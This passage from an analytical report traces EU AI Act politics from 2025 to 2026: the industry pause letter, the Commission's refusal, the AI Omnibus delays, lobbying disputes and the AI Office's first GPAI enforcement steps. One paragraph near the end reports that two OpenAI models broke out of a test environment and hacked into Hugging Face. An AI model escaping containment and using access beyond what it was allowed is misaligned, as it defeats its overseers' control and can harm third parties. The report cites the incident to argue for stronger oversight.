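| Large established companies (about 20) | BNP Paribas, Airbus, Philips | Duties as makers or users of high-risk systems |
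| US model makers that did not sign | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | GPAI duties for new models |

A few of the younger companies, such as the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, train their own models, but these may be too specialised to count as GPAI models.

Nearly all the signatories stood to benefit mainly from the half of the request about high-risk systems. A bank that scores loan applications or a company that sells hiring software would have had two more years to comply. Some of the industrial firms might have gained less than they hoped. The letter gave August 2026 as the date for high-risk duties, but AI in regulated products such as medical devices already had until August 2027. The letter did not specify whether that date should also move.

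The GPAI half of the pause would have helped few of the signatories. It would have benefited Mistral, Black Forest Labs and their investors, including zu Fürstenberg's firm, but the largest beneficiaries would have been companies outside the campaign. Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, two of the experts who led work on the Code, described GPAI providers as "predominantly non-European". Caroli and Uuk wrote that only "a handful" of companies faced the strictest rules, those for models with systemic risk.

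US companies were asking for much the same thing through their lobby group, CCIA Europe. On 5 June it told the Commission that "additional time is needed" for the GPAI rules, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. It later urged EU leaders to pause the Act, as InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* reported. Their interests overlapped, but there is no sign that the European signatories were acting for the US companies.

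Pausing the GPAI duties would even have disadvantaged downstream companies. Personio and Parloa were asking the Commission to postpone model providers' duty under Article 53 to inform the companies that build on their models. With the high-risk duties paused too, these companies would have needed the information less urgently, but they would have spent two more years choosing and building on models with no legal right to it.

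How much the US companies would have gained from a pause is debatable. Caroli and Uuk noted that many leading developers had already published safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. If so, a pause would have saved them little work. But it would have left them free to drop a practice whenever it became inconvenient. Google had shown that this could happen when it published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro late that spring.

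Supporters of a pause replied that small companies would suffer most from a hurried start. The startup founders and investors who wrote on 30 June had made this argument to Sifted, and the July signatories wanted simplification to help small and large companies alike. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop held in autumn 2025, offers some support for the argument. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, called the deadlines "simply not feasible". The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software firm, said it could probably cope with a separate assessment under the Act, but such audits were a huge effort, especially for smaller companies. But Empion, whose recruitment software is of a kind the Act treats as high-risk, had begun its risk analyses early and said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible".

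These are the views of a few companies, not measurements of cost, and the study has links to the campaign. The German AI Association supported the study, and Robert Kilian, one of its three authors, had signed the July letter for that association. Still, fixed legal costs plausibly weigh more on a company of twenty people than on Airbus.

Small companies' costs support a narrower delay than the letter requested. Few small companies train GPAI models, so their costs are a reason to postpone only the high-risk duties, or to postpone those duties only for small companies. They do not support giving the same two years to TotalEnergies, and still less to Google.

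### The Commission's refusal and the views of MEPs

The Commission turned the request down the next day, 4 July. According to IAPP, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period, there is no pause," and added that the Act's deadlines were legal obligations.

The Commission had little choice on the GPAI duties. Kai Zenner, who runs MEP Axel Voss's office, had pointed out in June that any change to the Act would have to go back through the legislative process, IAPP reported. Parliament and the member states would have had thirty days to agree on a change. The duties began on schedule on 2 August.

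The refusal was less firm on high-risk systems. In early June, Commission vice-president Virkkunen had left open postponing parts of the Act if the supporting documents were late, and around the time of the letter she promised a decision by the end of August, according to IAPP. Another Commission spokesperson said all options remained open for the simplification package planned for the end of the year. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described the refusal as applying to a general grace period and only "at this stage". The high-risk dates did move in 2026, so companies that read Regnier's words as final would have been misled.

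Few MEPs took a public position on a pause that summer. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara said that a delay was "acceptable", but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". That is close to the view Voss's office had taken in June. Zenner later argued against a pause in *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion piece he wrote with Sebastian Hallensleben, who had chaired the standards committee. They wrote that a pause might look prudent at first glance but that the EU should stay the course. Hallensleben's involvement is striking because his committee's lateness was the best argument for delay. But Zenner was not speaking for Voss, and the eight people who wrote to Virkkunen in March do not seem to have taken a joint position on the pause. Their letter was about the risks that providers must assess, and someone could insist on those and still accept a later date for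 the rules on hiring software.

Calls for a pause continued after the summer, including from Mario Draghi. On 22 September, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), Commission official Yvo Volman told Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", wording that left room for a partial one.

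## The amended Act and the dispute over who shaped it, November 2025 to December 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the partial delay that Volman's wording had left open. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for GPAI models, which had taken effect that August.

### From proposal to law

The member states settled their negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that MEPs voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a text with fixed starting dates. Talks then collapsed, mainly over AI in machinery and medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

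Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the member states on 29 June. The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July, postponing most high-risk duties six days before they would have begun. Some companies, such as the recruitment software maker Empion, had prepared early for the original date.

In the preamble, lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems were late, which was true. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025. The Commission was also late. Until 23 June it was still consulting on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

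Amnesty, EDRi and other groups objected that the Commission had made no impact assessment, though they had asked for one in July 2025. An assessment could have compared what companies would save with the harm that unregulated high-risk systems might do during the delay. The preamble contains no estimate of either and mentions only a risk of a "significant increase in implementation costs" if the duties started on time. The objection is stronger against the permanent changes to the high-risk rules, which had no such deadline, than against the delay, because the standards were going to miss August 2026 whatever an assessment found.

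### The pause letter and the adopted text

The table sets the requests in the letter of July 2025 beside the law as the European Union adopted it.

| Subject | Request | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and exams | Two years, to August 2028 | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | No separate date | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
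| GPAI duties | Two years, to August 2027 | No delay |
| Simpler high-risk rules | Yes, without details | Narrower definition, less paperwork for smaller companies, separate rules for machinery |
| Simpler GPAI rules | Yes, without details | Articles 53 and 55 unchanged |

The signatories therefore got two thirds of the extra time they wanted for systems such as hiring software, and no extra time for the GPAI duties. Mistral, one of the few signatories those duties directly affect, signed the Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Mistral evidently thought it could comply without the two extra years.

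The delay will exempt some high-risk systems for much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Lawmakers moved this cut-off along with the starting date. A company that launches CV-sorting software in November 2027 can still sell the same version to private employers in 2032 without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions will probably end sooner. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

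Lawmakers also extended some of the Act's relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have up to 750 employees, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. These companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and authorities must take their size into account when judging their quality management. Their maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is now €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while for large companies it is whichever is higher. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million. This relief addresses the complaint about fixed costs but doesn't help Airbus or BNP Paribas. The delay, however, applies to companies of every size.

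Two changes particularly help manufacturers. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The Act's high-risk requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. Factory robots will face much the same demands under those rules if the Commission does this faithfully, but a delay will leave a gap in coverage.

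The closest the amended Act came to relieving GPAI providers was giving them four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already on the market. When a high-risk system contains another company's AI model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the system's maker needs. Lawmakers added to the providers' burden by introducing fines for breaking this rule, which will apply to hiring software from December 2027. The change partly addresses the scientists' June 2025 complaint that small companies would have to do the large providers' compliance work, but a startup with ten employees will still have little bargaining power over the terms.

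Lawmakers did less about Hugo Weber's fear that 27 national regulators would interpret the Act differently. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and of many AI systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose AI model. Downstream companies still answer to national authorities.

### The study of January 2026

While Parliament and the member states were preparing their positions, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). They compared changes that the Commission had proposed to the AI Act and EU privacy law with papers in which companies or their lobby groups had asked for something similar. They also reported that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen by a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

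The study is about US technology companies. It does not mention zu Fürstenberg or the EU AI Champions Initiative. Three of its comparisons concern the AI Act:

| Commission proposal | Who had asked for something similar | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| End public registration of systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Registration stays, with two entries fewer |
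| Postpone the high-risk duties | CCIA Europe, DigitalEurope, Meta | Postponed to fixed dates |
| Allow sensitive personal data for finding bias in any AI system | Google, the lobby group ITI | Allowed where "strictly necessary" |

The first proposal would have made providers' judgments much harder to check by removing a registration duty. A company whose product falls in a sensitive area, such as recruitment, can avoid the high-risk duties if it decides that the product poses no significant risk. It must then register the product in a public database, which is the only place where outsiders can see that the company has made this decision. Dot Europe, whose members include large US technology companies, had asked for this duty to be removed.

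Parliament and the member states kept the duty but reduced the information companies must provide. *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter on Amnesty International's website, objected that companies would no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or their reasons for exempting it. The adopted law drops both requirements. National authorities can still demand the company's full assessment, but journalists and rejected job applicants cannot. The letter also criticized lawmakers for weakening bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the adopted text, an equality body that wants a company's documents under the Act must request them through the market surveillance authority, an extra step. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws.

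The comparisons show that large companies wanted these changes and had asked for them before the Commission acted, but not that the Commission acted because of the requests. Many others had asked for a delay, including Poland, the Czech Republic, Mario Draghi and the signatories of the July letter, and the standards were late. The Commission would therefore have had good reason to propose a delay even without any lobbying by Meta. The method also starts from what the Commission proposed, so it leaves out requests that failed, such as Meta's request for a pause in the whole Act.

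A match between a company's request and the Commission's proposal is stronger evidence of influence when few others made the same request. The proposals on registration and sensitive data fit that description better than the delay does. The Act already let companies use sensitive data to correct bias in high-risk systems. Google had asked the Commission to extend this permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", which is roughly what the Commission proposed. The extension can also be defended on public-interest grounds, since a company cannot easily tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it. Lawmakers accepted the extension but kept the Act's safeguards, such as the requirement to delete the data once the company has corrected the bias.

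The spending figures are weaker evidence because they cover the whole digital industry and all EU digital policy. They indicate how much lobbying the industry can afford, not what it achieved on this law. The researchers were careful elsewhere, concluding that insurers had probably mattered more than technology companies on automated decisions under privacy law.

They also warned of an alliance between large technology companies and the far right. Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times in the current parliamentary term, compared with once in the previous one. Those meetings may have affected other legislation, but they cannot explain Parliament's position on the AI Omnibus, because a majority of 569 needed many votes from the centre and the left.

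### The European Tech Creators and the AI envoy

In 2026 critics also focused on European companies. Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed the European Tech Creators, whose chief executives meet Commission President von der Leyen regularly. The group wants faster deregulation, easier mergers and a completed single market. Airbus, ASML and Mistral had signed the pause letter.

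Its chief executives met von der Leyen in late April, and the deal on the AI Omnibus followed on 7 May. The Next Web noted the timing but added that Germany had been pressing for lighter rules independently. Parliament had already adopted the new dates in March, so the meeting cannot account for them. The treatment of machinery was still open, however, and both Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, and Germany, with its large engineering industry, had an obvious interest in it. Lobbying can also influence a government's position. On privacy law, the watchdogs' study linked a German proposal to limit people's access to their own data with a similar request from Google.

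Guillaume Faury, the head of Airbus, did not deny that the group was lobbying. "If it is a lobbying exercise, it's a lobbying exercise for successful Europe," he said. His reply defended the companies' aims, but critics were objecting to their access to von der Leyen. Neither startups nor civil-society groups have a comparable standing arrangement with her.

The second dispute was about Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, whom von der Leyen appointed as special envoy for industrial AI. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported the backlash on 5 June and wrote that Siemens had "helped roll back the AI Act" weeks earlier. Centre-left MEPs and watchdogs thought the Commission was too close to companies it regulates. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that Snabe owns shares in the US company C3.ai and sits on the board of Temasek,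 a Singaporean investor with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba.

The Commission replied that it saw no conflict of interest in Snabe's role at Siemens, and his advisory post is unpaid. ASML's Christophe Fouquet said that von der Leyen had "asked someone from the industry to come and help" and that critics were responding to his help with accusations. An adviser on industrial AI does need to know industry, but the lack of a salary doesn't address the worry that Snabe might give advice that benefits Siemens or companies in which he has a stake. There is no evidence that he has given such advice, and his appointment came too late to affect the main terms of the AI Omnibus.

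Many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that *Politico* interviewed about the EU's simplification drive found it too slow and complicated, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). Martynas Barysas of the employers' group BusinessEurope said cutting burdens was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. Their complaints covered roughly a dozen packages, on subjects from chemicals to defence. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law.

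### Enforcement of the GPAI duties

Wilson Sonsini noted that the AI Omnibus did not change when the Commission could begin enforcing the GPAI duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel providers to cooperate, where before it could only ask. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

In announcing the start of enforcement, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The lawmakers who wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 had argued for this reading of the Act.

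The Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to GPAI providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents GPAI providers, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and a channel for downstream companies to report a model provider that withholds information it owes them.

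Some critics had feared that the Office would be too timid. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs called in an open letter for full use of the new powers. Stan (2026) reported on the letter in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the powers took effect. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said they wanted to make the request before the first decisions because the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She thought the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and should not wait for a major incident.

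An incident that same month made the request more urgent. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he too wanted the Office to be more active. It is uncertain whether Article 55 required OpenAI to report the incident to the Office, but a regulator that learns of such incidents from a blog is poorly placed to prevent more of them.

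Staffing limits what the Office can do. About 35 people work on enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press. Virkkunen's wider count, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, is 40 people working on AI safety, still well short of the 100 that scientists and civil-society groups demanded in 2025. The AI Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

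The Office said before August that dialogue with companies would remain its main tool. That may work with providers that have signed the Code, since they have already accepted detailed commitments. It is less likely to work with Meta, which refused to sign. The Office does not appear to have fined any GPAI provider by early December 2026, but four months is a short time for a case that depends on testing a model and hearing the company's defence.
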